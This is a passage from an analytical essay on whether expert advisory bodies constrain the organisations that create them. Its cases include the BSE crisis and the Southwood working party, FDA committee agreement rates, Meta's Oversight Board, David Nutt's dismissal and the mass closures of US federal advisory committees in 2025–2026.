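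Some contracts protected vendors' secrets, and police systems raised security questions, but the city could still have shown members a few ordinary systems in confidence. Officials who wanted the experts' help with a problem would have had good reason to let them see it.

The task force's November 2019 report was therefore general. It recommended creating a central office to guide agencies and giving the public more information about their systems, but it named no system that the city should change or stop using. De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer the same day. The city eliminated the post in early 2022 under his successor, Eric Adams. In 2023, the state comptroller's auditors found that the city had no effective framework for governing AI.

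The public eventually got part of what the members had wanted when Local Law 35 of 2022 required agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use. The City Council could impose that duty because it had the legal power its task force lacked.

### BSE and the Southwood working party

Britain's BSE crisis is better documented, because a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips (Phillips Inquiry, 2000) obtained officials' papers and questioned the people involved. BSE, or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that government vets identified in cattle in 1986. In 1988 the government appointed four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to advise on its implications, including any danger to people.

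They reported in February 1989 that the risk to humans appeared remote. They had almost no direct evidence and reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease in sheep that had apparently never harmed anyone who ate mutton. They therefore added that if their assessment was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

The Phillips Inquiry found that in later years people repeatedly cited the Southwood report as if it had scientifically established that the risk was low, when it was a provisional opinion. In Boswell's terms, the government used the report to back its existing position that British beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 ministers announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease in young people, and the disease has killed 178 people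 in Britain.

Ministers and officials believed that the risk was remote and feared an irrational panic, and Lord Phillips did not conclude that the government had lied. That makes the case more troubling, because the reassurance also influenced the people giving it. In November 1989 the government banned the riskiest cattle offal from all human food, a much stronger step than the working party's advice to keep it out of baby food. The inquiry found that ministers played down the ban's importance for public health. Slaughterhouses then applied it carelessly, and inspectors who had heard that beef was safe anyway had little reason to enforce it strictly.

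The working party was partly responsible. The inquiry criticised it for not explaining clearly how it had reached its view of the risk, which made it easier for others to treat a guess as a finding.

### How advice comes to serve the organisation

The three cases point to six mechanisms, though the evidence for them is uneven.

- **Choice of members.** None of Southwood's four scientists was a specialist in diseases like BSE, so they depended heavily on the agriculture ministry's own researchers. An organisation can also change the members later, as the US health secretary did in 2025 when he replaced the whole vaccine committee.
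- **Narrow questions.** The Commission first asked its AI group how responsible developers should behave. That question presupposes that somebody will build the system, so a proposal for a ban sounds off the subject. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, also faults the group's later report for neglecting who holds power over data and computing infrastructure.
- **Withheld data.** Without facts about particular systems, New York's task force could offer only general principles, which no agency had much reason to fear.
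- **Drafting by the secretariat.** Officials from the agriculture and health ministries served as secretaries to the Southwood working party and did much of the drafting. This is the least certain of the six, since the members reviewed the text and there is little sign that officials imposed conclusions on them.
- **Selective quotation.** A report with a reassuring conclusion and a separate warning is easy to misuse. Southwood's members would have been harder to misquote if they had put the size of the risk and the weakness of their evidence in one sentence.
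- **Delay.** Klöver and Fanta report that the EU group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. In New York more than two years passed between Vacca's bill and the task force's report, and the city published no source code in the meantime.

Companies volunteer for panels that affect them, lawyers worry about confidential contracts, and ministries lend staff because a part-time panel needs help. The combined effect can favour the organisation that appoints the panel, even if nobody planned it, because that organisation or its allies make each of these choices.

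Members may also limit their own advice. Southwood later explained that his group had not proposed a wider ban on offal because it expected the ministry to refuse. This is hard to detect afterwards because the ministry accepts the weaker advice and so appears to have listened to its experts.

### Can a body created for show constrain its creator?

The Southwood working party also gave advice that is hard to reconcile with the sceptical view. In the spring of 1988 farmers could still send cattle with BSE to be slaughtered for food. Officials had proposed destroying the animals and paying compensation, but the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, was reluctant to commit the money. Southwood's group first met in June and immediately advised the government to destroy the carcasses. A compulsory slaughter scheme with compensation was in force by August.

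MacGregor had no legal duty to comply. But the government had told the public that eminent scientists were looking into the danger, so it would have struggled to defend letting people eat sick cows after those scientists had objected. Whatever the motives for appointing them, their appointment made this advice too embarrassing to refuse.

The best argument against the sceptics is that experts can lend an organisation credibility only if people think they might disagree with it. Appointing experts who look more distinguished and independent gives the organisation better cover, but also exposes it to more damage if they object. The organisation may also have to live up to its own publicity. The Commission promoted "trustworthy AI" around the world on the strength of its expert group's guidelines, and would then have struggled to propose a law that ignored them.

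But the risk to the organisation is often small. Southwood recommended one specific step on carcasses, and anyone could see whether the government had taken it. His warning about uncertainty included no action that outsiders could check, and within a few years it was getting little attention. New York's task force asked for an office, which the mayor could create in a day, and the city later quietly dropped the post.

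Experts also have to be willing to embarrass the organisation. Dignum and Floridi got their way on long-term risks by threatening to resign. Metzinger signed the guidelines and criticised them afterwards. He may have judged that a weak text was better than none, and the later history of the AI Act partly supports that view. But by signing, he gave up his bargaining power when it was greatest and helped the Commission present a united group.

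Selznick's theory fits this pattern better than the cruder claim that advisory bodies are purely symbolic. Advisers gained something when they had power of their own, such as a reputation the government needed, or when a legislature took up their ideas. In New York in 2019 they had neither, and the city conceded almost nothing.

These cases can't settle whether advisory bodies *mainly* serve their creators, because that is a claim about frequency. People remember the EU group, the New York task force and BSE because members protested or a disaster followed. A panel that quietly persuaded a department to change a safety standard would attract no inquiry, and if Boswell is right, the department might never mention it. Sceptics also need to say what evidence would count against their view. No record could prove them wrong if they treat rejected advice as proof that a panel was for show and accepted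 advice as proof that its members were compliant.

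## How often advice is followed, and what that figure shows

Finding out what normally happens to advice requires counting ordinary decisions. The best counts come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. It can ask a committee of outside experts, usually with a few patient or consumer representatives, to vote in public on a drug. The votes are only advisory, and anyone can compare them with the agency's later decisions.

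*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. It compares 298 votes with the FDA's later actions, leaving out ties, votes that a second vote replaced, and meetings that didn't vote on a relevant decision. By November 2022 the FDA had done what the committee recommended in 262 of the 298 cases, or 88 per cent.

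Two other studies found slightly lower rates. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including some on medical devices, and found that the FDA departed from the advice 22 per cent of the time. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 85 per cent agreement across 88 drug meetings.

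BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports the newest count, by the investment bank Jefferies. The FDA went against three of its committees' seven votes in 2025, compared with 16 per cent of votes from 2020 to 2024. It approved two cancer drugs after negative votes and refused another company's product after a positive one. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend. If the FDA's underlying rate were still 16 per cent, it would go against three or more votes out of seven by chance in about one year in eleven.

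| Count | Period | Votes compared | Agreement rate | Direction of departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 | 78% | 75% towards refusal or restriction |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 | 88% | on new drugs, 20 of 25 towards approval |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88 | 85% | not given for whole committees |
| Jefferies, in BioSpace | 2025 | 7 | 57% | 2 of 3 towards approval |

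The two largest studies appear to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers, mainly because the researchers waited different lengths of time after the vote. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the agency had done within a year. In the later study, a year after the votes on new drugs, the FDA had not approved 22 of the 149 drugs with a positive vote and had approved 8 of the 66 with a negative one. At that point, 73 per cent of its departures from the advice were stricter than the advice, almost the same share as in the earlier study.

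The FDA later approved most of the 22, along with more of the drugs that committees had opposed. By November 2022 it had followed 97 per cent of positive votes on new drugs but only 67 per cent of negative ones. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. So the agency often takes longer than its advisers to support a drug, but it eventually approves more drugs than they do. Some of the late approvals probably rested on new evidence and so did not overrule the committee, but the FDA usually didn't ask the committee to review that evidence. It brought eight drugs back for a second vote, including six that had failed the first. All eight passed and were approved.

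Advice to restrict a product already on sale may be followed less often. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that in Zhang's sample the FDA did not follow 13 of 27 votes on safety, and was more lenient than its advisers in 12 of those 13. Daval and colleagues found that the agency departed from only three of 26 safety votes, but in all three it declined to take a step its advisers wanted.

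### Why the drug committees met less often

An agreement rate covers only the questions that an agency asks, and the FDA has been asking fewer. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval*, from a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reports that committees had reviewed 59 per cent of the new drugs approved in 2011 but only 6 per cent of those approved in 2021. Public Citizen counted 41 meeting days across all the FDA's committees in 2024 and 15 in 2025, when the health department was also closing many other committees. Both totals overstate the number of separate meetings because they count a joint meeting once for each committee that took part.

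In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from committee meetings on individual drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, he said the meetings took a great deal of work for both the company and the agency, and he wanted committees to spend their time on broader questions, such as how to measure whether a drug for muscular dystrophy works. He also thought the meetings were redundant because the FDA had begun publishing the letters it sends companies to explain why it refused their drugs.

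The point about workload is reasonable, and a committee that settled how to test a whole class of drugs could affect more decisions than one that voted on a single product. The point about the letters is weak. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that the public learns from a refusal letter what the agency has already decided, whereas the agency uses a meeting to seek outside views before it decides. The letters also cover only refusals, not the drugs that the FDA approves over its advisers' objections, which go to patients.

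Staffing may have mattered too. An insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the agency from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a cancer meeting in May 2025. Tidmarsh later appeared to retract his remarks, and he resigned in November.

The FDA's advisory committees resumed meetings on individual products in July 2026, two months after the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned. *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026) counts only two meetings on drug approvals during his time in charge. In September the FDA (2026) called the committees "a cornerstone" of its work and advertised for new members. The acting commissioner who announced this has since resigned too, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner is taking over. With this change in leadership, it is unclear how long the meetings will continue.

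### Binding and non-binding decisions at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board makes both binding decisions and advisory recommendations, so the two can be compared within one body. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the board to review its decisions about what people may post. The members are outsiders, including lawyers, journalists and former politicians, and Meta funds the board through a trust. The board chooses cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations on general policy are advisory only, but Meta must respond to them, normally within 60 days.

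In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board issued a binding order to take down a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened political opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up as newsworthy. The board also made a nonbinding recommendation that Meta suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him.

Meta has generally obeyed the Oversight Board's rulings on posts. In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had also implemented 75 per cent of the more than 300 policy recommendations the board had made since 2021. That figure, which looks good for advice without legal force, depends on what counts as "implemented", and the board and Meta each decide that for themselves.

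The Oversight Board's staff check whether Meta has published evidence that it carried out a recommendation, fully or partly. Separate categories cover recommendations on which Meta only reports progress, and those it says it has carried out or was already following, but without publishing proof. A headline figure can combine several of these categories. When the board reviewed its first 191 recommendations in 2023, it said Meta had implemented or reported progress on about two-thirds, so that figure included unfinished work.

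Meta's own figures usually describe what it intends to do. In its first quarterly update, in 2021, the company said it was implementing 14 of 18 recommendations fully or in part. In March 2023 it promised to adopt 26 of 32, fully or in part, after the board criticised "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and business partners extra review before removal. One proposal it refused was to label some of the protected accounts publicly, which would have let outsiders see who got special treatment. Someone who thought secrecy was the main problem could reasonably say that Meta had rejected the most important part of the advice, even though it accepted 81 per cent of the recommendations at least in part.

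On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, relax its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender, and stop automatically searching for less serious violations. These were probably the largest changes to Meta's content policies since the Oversight Board began work, and Meta had not asked the board for a formal opinion on them. In April the board criticised Meta for acting hastily and for not showing that it had examined the effects on human rights, and recommended that it examine them. The board still had power over individual posts, and ordered Meta to remove three about the previous summer's riots in Britain.

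The changes did not reduce the implementation rate, because Meta had never referred them to the board. In January 2026 the company referred a new subject, permanent account bans, but Meta chose the subject and the timing.

A ruling usually concerns one post and is easy for Meta to carry out, while a recommendation may require new software or a different policy for billions of users. The gap between nearly full compliance with rulings and 75 per cent with recommendations may therefore not be due to binding power alone. Meta might well have obeyed most rulings on single posts voluntarily, and it might never have agreed to a board whose policy recommendations were binding.

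### Why an agreement rate doesn't measure influence

Suppose an agency puts 100 questions to a committee, and its officials already favour the answer the committee will give on 70 of them. The agency's final decisions match the advice on 78 questions, so its agreement rate is 78 per cent. If the agency kept all 70 of those positions, the advice changed its decision on 8 of the other 30 questions, or 27 per cent.

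The same agreement rate could come from a committee that changed nothing or from one that changed most of the contested cases:

| Agreed before the advice | Agreed after it | Contested cases | Cases changed | Share of contested cases changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 78 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| 70 | 78 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| 40 | 78 | 60 | 38 | 63% |

The table's figures hold only if the agency kept all its earlier agreements with the committee. If it started with 70 agreements and then changed its mind on 5, perhaps because a company sent in new data, it must have come round to the committee's view in 13 contested cases to reach 78. New data might also explain some of those 13 changes, so a change towards the committee's view doesn't prove that the committee caused it.

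Much of the agreement measured in real cases could occur without the advice having any influence. In Daval's sample of 207 votes on new drugs, the committees favoured 71 per cent and the FDA eventually approved 78 per cent. If the agency had approved the same number of drugs at random, it would have matched the vote about 62 per cent of the time. The actual rate was 88 per cent, so the votes and decisions are clearly related. But the committee and the agency read the same trial results, and two competent groups would often reach the same conclusion independently.

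Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement: advisers convince the FDA, advisers predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA arranges the committee to favour the decision it wants. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets their results as a sign that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids consulting them again before a controversial reversal. That is possible, but a shortage of staff or time could also explain why the FDA seldom consults them again.

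The agency's control over the questions is easier to document. Committees normally vote on questions that the FDA gives them, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). In July 2026, one committee considered deramiocel, Capricor's treatment for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The committee voted nine to three that the data did not provide substantial evidence that the treatment worked, according to AJMC's *FDA Advisory Panel Votes Against Approval of Deramiocel for DMD* (2026). Muscular Dystrophy News' *FDA advisers reject evidence for Duchenne heart therapy* reports Capricor's objections that the question covered a narrower use than the company had applied for, and that the members never voted on whether the overall benefits outweighed the risks. Capricor wants approval, but a different question might have produced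 a different vote.

The FDA had also cancelled an advisory committee meeting on deramiocel in 2025 and then refused the drug without one. If it refuses again, a researcher will count that as agreement with the committee, although the agency took its position a year before the committee voted.

A change of members can have the same effect. Peptides are short chains of amino acids that some people inject to try to heal injuries or look younger, usually with little evidence from human trials. In 2023 the FDA effectively barred specialist pharmacies from making several of them. Earlier members of the FDA's committee on pharmacy-made drugs, mostly university experts, voted against a series of peptides. Health Secretary Kennedy wanted wider access. The new panel consisted mainly of people who prescribe, produce or promote peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts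 who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026).

In July 2026 that panel backed one peptide, BPC-157, by eight votes to six with one abstention, although FDA staff had advised against it in documents published before the meeting. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) reports that most of the yes votes came from members who represented or advised telehealth companies. Many of them argued that patients were already buying the drugs from unregulated sellers and would be safer getting them from a pharmacy. The panel supported six of the seven peptides it considered, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list* (2026). If the FDA now permits those six, its agreement rate will rise, and the panel's advice will have prevailed over that of the agency's own scientists. That normally looks like strong evidence of influence,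 but the health secretary had made his preference known before the panel met.

Advisers can also raise the agreement rate by asking only for what they expect to get, as Southwood's group did over cattle offal. Each proposal they drop is a likely disagreement that never gets counted. But the rate also leaves out influence that advisers have before they give any advice. Meta often reverses its decision about a post when the Oversight Board selects the case, before the board rules. A drug company that expects a hostile committee may run another trial before the committee reviews its drug.

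Finally, the figure depends on what researchers count as following advice. When a committee voted on several possible uses of a drug, Daval and colleagues treated support for any one of them as a positive vote. They could not systematically check whether the FDA approved the same use that the committee had backed, so their count could overstate agreement. Counts can also understate it. Advisers once voted to defer a decision on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until trial results came in, and the FDA approved that use after the results arrived. A simple comparison would record this as an approval after a negative vote, even though the agency had waited as its advisers wanted.

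### A better study

Measuring influence requires a record of what the organisation meant to do before it heard the advice. The FDA supplies part of this, because its staff publish briefing documents before a meeting. Researchers who didn't know the vote or the final decision could grade each document as leaning towards approval, leaning against it, or undecided. They could then compare the cases where the committee disagreed with the staff to similar applications that no committee saw. If officials changed their minds more often after a contrary vote, the advice would probably be the reason. This method is limited because the staff's view may differ from that of the decision-makers, as the peptide case shows.

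Another test is to compare approval rates for drugs that narrowly win a committee's vote and drugs that narrowly lose. A drug that wins seven to six is probably not much better than one that loses by the same margin, so a large difference between the two groups would suggest that the vote itself affects the decision. But officials also listen to the discussion and may treat a seven-to-six vote as no advice at all, so the test would be a poor guide to the influence of a nearly unanimous committee.

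The most convincing study design would be a lottery. The FDA would list the applications that deserved a committee meeting, record a confidential provisional decision on each, and choose at random which ones went to a committee. Researchers would then compare how often the provisional decisions changed with and without a meeting. The comparison would measure the whole effect of holding a meeting, including any extra care officials take because they must defend their reasoning in public.

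Such a trial would need far more meetings than the agency has held recently. Suppose officials change 10 per cent of their provisional decisions without a meeting and 25 per cent with one. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 100 applications in each group. The committees voted on 26 new drugs in 2012, and at that rate the FDA could finish the trial in about four years. At the 2025 rate of seven votes a year, it would take more than fourteen years.

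## What happens to advisers who give unwelcome advice

Agreement rates don't show what happened to the people who gave the advice. If a minister dismisses one adviser for an unwelcome conclusion, the next may soften hers, which would raise the agreement rate. Rules on appointment and removal matter most when advice is unwelcome, so the informative cases are those in which a government disliked the advice and had the power to remove the adviser.

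### David Nutt and the drugs council

On 30 October 2009 Britain's home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chairman of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Nutt is a psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain. The council had firmer legal standing than most advisory bodies because Parliament had created it by statute in 1971 and ministers had to consult it before changing a drug's legal class. A drug's class sets the penalties for possessing or selling it. But the statute did not protect members from dismissal.

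The dispute had been building for more than a year. In 2008 the council advised leaving cannabis in Class C, the lowest class, but the government moved it to Class B. In February 2009 the council advised moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B, and the government refused. Nutt had meanwhile published an article comparing ecstasy with horse riding. He estimated that riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses, and asked why society judged the two risks so differently. Johnson's predecessor, Jacqui Smith, told him to apologise.

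In July Nutt gave a lecture in London, which came out as a pamphlet in October. It included a ranking of 20 drugs by harm, in which alcohol came fifth and tobacco ninth, ahead of cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. He also accused Smith of distorting and devaluing scientific research. Johnson said he dismissed Nutt because a government adviser could not also campaign against government policy, and because Nutt was confusing the public about the difference between scientific advice and policy. He didn't base the dismissal on any error in the ranking.

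Johnson was partly right. Although how harmful a drug is may be a largely scientific question, how severely to punish people for possessing it is a political choice. Nutt was attacking a choice that ministers had already made. In Pielke's terms, he had moved from science arbiter to issue advocate, though he did so openly. But he was an unpaid adviser speaking as an academic, and much of what he said repeated advice his council had already published. If a chairman can't repeat published advice after ministers reject it, ministers control who hears the advice as well as whether to follow it.

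Two members of the council resigned within days of the dismissal, and three more followed on 10 November after a meeting with Johnson. Another two left the next spring, one of them complaining that political pressure had rushed the council into backing a ban on the stimulant mephedrone.

The government's principles of scientific advice, published in March 2010, allow advisers to communicate their advice in public, subject to ordinary confidentiality, even when it appears to conflict with policy. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first. These rules would have covered much of Nutt's lecture. But the principles are not law and do not restrict dismissals. They also include a clause that neither ministers nor advisers should act to undermine mutual trust, which Johnson could easily have used against Nutt.

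A year later Parliament weakened the council's formal protection in one respect, by dropping a rule that its members must include particular kinds of expert, such as a chemist, a pharmacist and a vet. The government defended the change as allowing more flexibility. Ministers must still consult the council, but they now have more freedom in choosing its members.

### Closing a board without a quarrel

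Governments also close advisory bodies without any dispute. In 2018 Britain set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on AI and data, with an advisory board of outside experts. Ministers had talked of putting the centre on a statutory footing but never did. In September 2023, two months before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, the government let the board members' terms end. It announced this in an update to a web page and said it would draw on a wider range of experts instead. The unit itself continued and later changed its name.

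Newspapers covered Nutt's dismissal for weeks, and it led to a set of written principles. The end of the data ethics board led to no resignations or reforms, because there was no rejected report to protest and the members had reached the end of their terms. A minister who wants less awkward advice therefore has a reason to prefer letting a board lapse to dismissing an adviser. Outsiders also find a lapse much harder to judge, since some boards do outlive their usefulness. President Nixon's abolition of his science committee in 1973 and the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 had official reasons of this kind, economy and duplication, but people doubted them because both bodies had a history of giving unwelcome advice.

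### The American closures of 2025

The same doubt applies to the United States in 2025, on a far larger scale. In February President Trump ordered agencies to close "unnecessary" advisory committees. He named several for closure, including one on long COVID, and told three senior assistants to look for more.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* used a government database to count committee closures. About 160 committees, roughly 15 per cent of the total, closed in the financial year that ended on 30 September 2025, compared with an average of 39 a year since 1997. The Trump administration had created six committees, whereas earlier administrations created about 47 a year, which kept the total fairly steady.

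Almost a third of the closures went against the recommendation of the agency that ran the committee. The Transportation Department wanted to keep a board where sellers of lithium-ion batteries and aircraft manufacturers discussed fire risks. The State Department argued that nothing could replace its council on American schools overseas, which had existed for 58 years. Both closed anyway. Bloomberg Law could not establish who in the White House made these decisions, or what counted as unnecessary when the agency disagreed.

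Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* gives a separate count of science panels, made by the journal Nature. The health department closed 77 committees in 2025, compared with two in the 2024 financial year. The National Science Foundation closed 14 of its 52, and NASA closed six of its 11. The Energy Department replaced six specialist panels with a single one for all its science.

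Committees that survived became less open. The health department's committees held 91 public meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous decade. The number of closed meetings, most of which are confidential reviews of grant applications, fell much less. NASA's committees met 10 times, compared with an average of 35.

Other organisations have published different totals. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* cites a figure from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. That figure is about as large as Bloomberg Law's, even though it covers only science agencies.

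| Who counted | Which committees | Period | Closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law | All federal agencies | Year to 30 September 2025 | about 160 |
| Union of Concerned Scientists, in Michigan Public | Science agencies | 2025 | 150 |
| Nature, in Scientific American | Science agencies | 2025 | more than 100 |
| Nature, in Scientific American | Health department | 2025 | 77 |

The counts differ partly because they cover different dates. Bloomberg Law counted by the government's financial year, which begins in October, so its figure includes six closures under President Biden and omits any after September 2025. What counts as a "science agency" is also a matter of judgement, which probably explains why the Union's figure is so much higher than Nature's. Bloomberg Law also counted only formal closures, so it left out committees that had no members left or had stopped meeting. All of these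 counts still show a large difference from earlier years.

### The case for closing them

The White House told Michigan Public that the closed committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". A spokesman, Kush Desai, told Nature that a glut of such committees had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kennedy objected to conflicts of interest on important panels.

Some scientists accept part of the case for closing committees. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run the science policy office at the National Institutes of Health, thinks agencies should regularly check whether each committee still justifies its cost, and that some become obsolete "vestiges". Merging panels can also make sense, because a single committee can compare a particle accelerator with a supercomputer, while six specialist committees, each defending its own field, would struggle to do so. But Juan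 Meza, a mathematician who sat on one of the six panels the Energy Department closed, wonders in Scientific American how good the advice can be if members may have only a passing knowledge of some of the subjects.

Cost is a weak argument for closing advisory committees. Most members are volunteers, though some receive about $200 a day. The Agriculture Department's committee on fruit and vegetables spent $81,000 in its last full year, mainly on flights to Washington, and its members had offered to meet online. Even the vaccine committee, one of the most influential in the government, has a budget of only about $1.2 million a year, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). Up to 19 members share $42,750 of that in pay and travel, and most of the rest pays for government staff.

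The best evidence against the official explanation is the share of closures that agencies opposed. An agency has its own reasons to keep a committee, including inertia, but it also knows better than anyone whether the committee is useful, and in 2025 the president's own appointees ran these agencies. If the White House had been closing committees that were no longer useful, the agencies would have resisted less. The administration closed the long COVID committee, whose 14 members included doctors and a patient, before its first meeting, so it had not had time to become obsolete.

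Very few of the closures look like punishment for particular advice, though. Nobody suggests, for example, that the fruit and vegetable committee was closed because its advice was unwelcome. NASA's astrophysics committee fits that description better. It had warned the agency to consult more widely before cutting the budgets of missions such as the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA closed it in August 2025, three months after the administration proposed halving the agency's science budget. NASA describes the closure as a restructuring and says it still hears from scientists through the National Academies and in other ways. Whatever the motive, members can no longer use the committee to put their advice on record. Its former chair, Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, told Michigan Public that members had thought it important to do so, even though NASA had sometimes ignored the advice.

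Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel had shown that presidents use committees as a counterweight to career staff. Feinstein told Bloomberg Law that he found the closures puzzling. A conservative president could have filled these seats with people who agreed with him, as the administration did in several important cases.

### Closing, replacing and going around

Congress created more than 580 of the federal government's advisory boards. Agencies cannot close many of these by themselves, but they can remove all their members. On the day Trump took office in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory boards. They included the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks, and a board on AI safety and security whose members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. By autumn the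 department had formally closed three boards and left about a dozen without any members.

An agency can get much the same result by not calling meetings. The National Institutes of Health still has an advisory committee to its director and a board, required by Congress, to review its management. According to Wolinetz, the agency convened neither in 2025, when it cancelled thousands of research projects and centralised control over its institutes. Both bodies would have been obvious places to discuss those changes.

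A government that empties an advisory board can't get the board's endorsement unless it appoints new members. Homeland Security refilled its Homeland Security Advisory Council with new members including Rudy Giuliani, the conservative radio host Mark Levin and the founder of Bikers for Trump. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lost his seat in the purge and then got it back.

The most important replacement was on the vaccine committee, where Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members on 9 June 2025. He accused the committee of conflicts of interest and called it a "rubber stamp" for drug companies. The rubber-stamp charge is hard to test from the committee's votes, just as agreement rates are hard to interpret, because the committee mostly considers vaccines that the FDA has already found safe and effective. Members who approved nearly all of them might have been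 under the companies' influence, or they might have judged the vaccines correctly.

Kennedy announced the first new members two days later. The new committee voted in June to stop the use of thimerosal, a preservative, in flu vaccines. In September it stopped routinely recommending COVID vaccines, and in December it voted eight to three to let the parents of most newborns decide whether to give them the hepatitis B vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopted all three recommendations. Kennedy also replaced the members of a federal committee on autism. Wolinetz thinks the government is using the new panels "to certify policy actions the administration wants to take", which would be a legitimising use of advice.

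Officials can also keep a committee in place but seek advice elsewhere. In April 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers who disputed the scientific consensus on climate change and asked them to review the evidence. The department did not announce the group, which met in private and produced a report challenging the government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Emails that later became public showed that the department's internal reviewers had called parts of the report "misleading" and "factually incorrect".

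Two campaigning organisations sued, arguing that Wright had set up an advisory committee without following the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which requires such committees to be balanced and to hold open meetings. A court ruled for them in January 2026. FACA can therefore be enforced against a secret committee, but only slowly. The report had been public for months by then, and the ruling could not undo its effect on people who had already read it. The lawsuit probably did more good by forcing the release of the emails than by winning the ruling.

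Kennedy's department also bypassed its vaccine committee, even after he had chosen the members. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children from 17 to 11, on the advice of three senior officials from other agencies who had countries such as Denmark in mind as examples. Kennedy could have asked his own appointees, so a hostile panel was apparently not his only difficulty. Perhaps he didn't want to wait, since even a friendly committee has to announce its meetings, hear evidence and vote in public, and any of these steps can go wrong.

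### The National Science Board

On 24 April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which advises and oversees the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research. Congress had given members six-year terms, but these offered little protection because no rule required the president to have a reason for ending them early.

The White House said that *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court's 2021 decision on patent judges, raised constitutional questions about a board with government powers whose members the Senate had not confirmed. It wanted the law updated so that the board could do the work Congress had intended. It did not accuse the members of giving bad advice.

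The legal question is real, because the board does more than advise. But the patent judges kept their jobs under new supervision, and the administration could have asked Congress for a similar change while leaving the board members in place. Instead, it dismissed them first, which left the foundation without its board while it was losing many of its other advisers.

### The vaccine committee in court

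The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over COVID vaccines, and the case later expanded to include Kennedy's changes to the vaccine committee. On 16 March, Murphy (2026) ruled in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the groups would probably win. His order is the most detailed examination so far of what FACA's requirement of "fairly balanced" membership means in practice.

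The government argued that all the new members had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of medical and research backgrounds. Murphy replied that balance depends on what a committee is for. This one exists to advise on vaccines, and its charter requires members who know about them. He reviewed the published credentials of the 15 members then serving and found that at most six had meaningful experience with vaccines. He assumed for that count that the two newest members, whom nobody had challenged, were qualified. Another six, including a psychiatrist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon, appeared to have no relevant expertise.

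He also looked at how Kennedy had chosen them. Selection used to take about two years, with public calls for candidates, letters of recommendation, checks for conflicts of interest and a review by a steering committee. This round took less than four months, even on the most generous reading. Murphy found it sufficient that Kennedy had departed from the department's own procedures without explaining why, and did not decide whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence on the committee.

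Murphy held that the CDC could not make the cut in childhood vaccines without the committee, because Congress had tied insurance cover and several public programmes to the committee's recommendations. The government claimed almost unlimited discretion. Murphy asked its lawyer whether a court could review a decision by the secretary to recommend a shot that gave people measles, and the lawyer said it could not.

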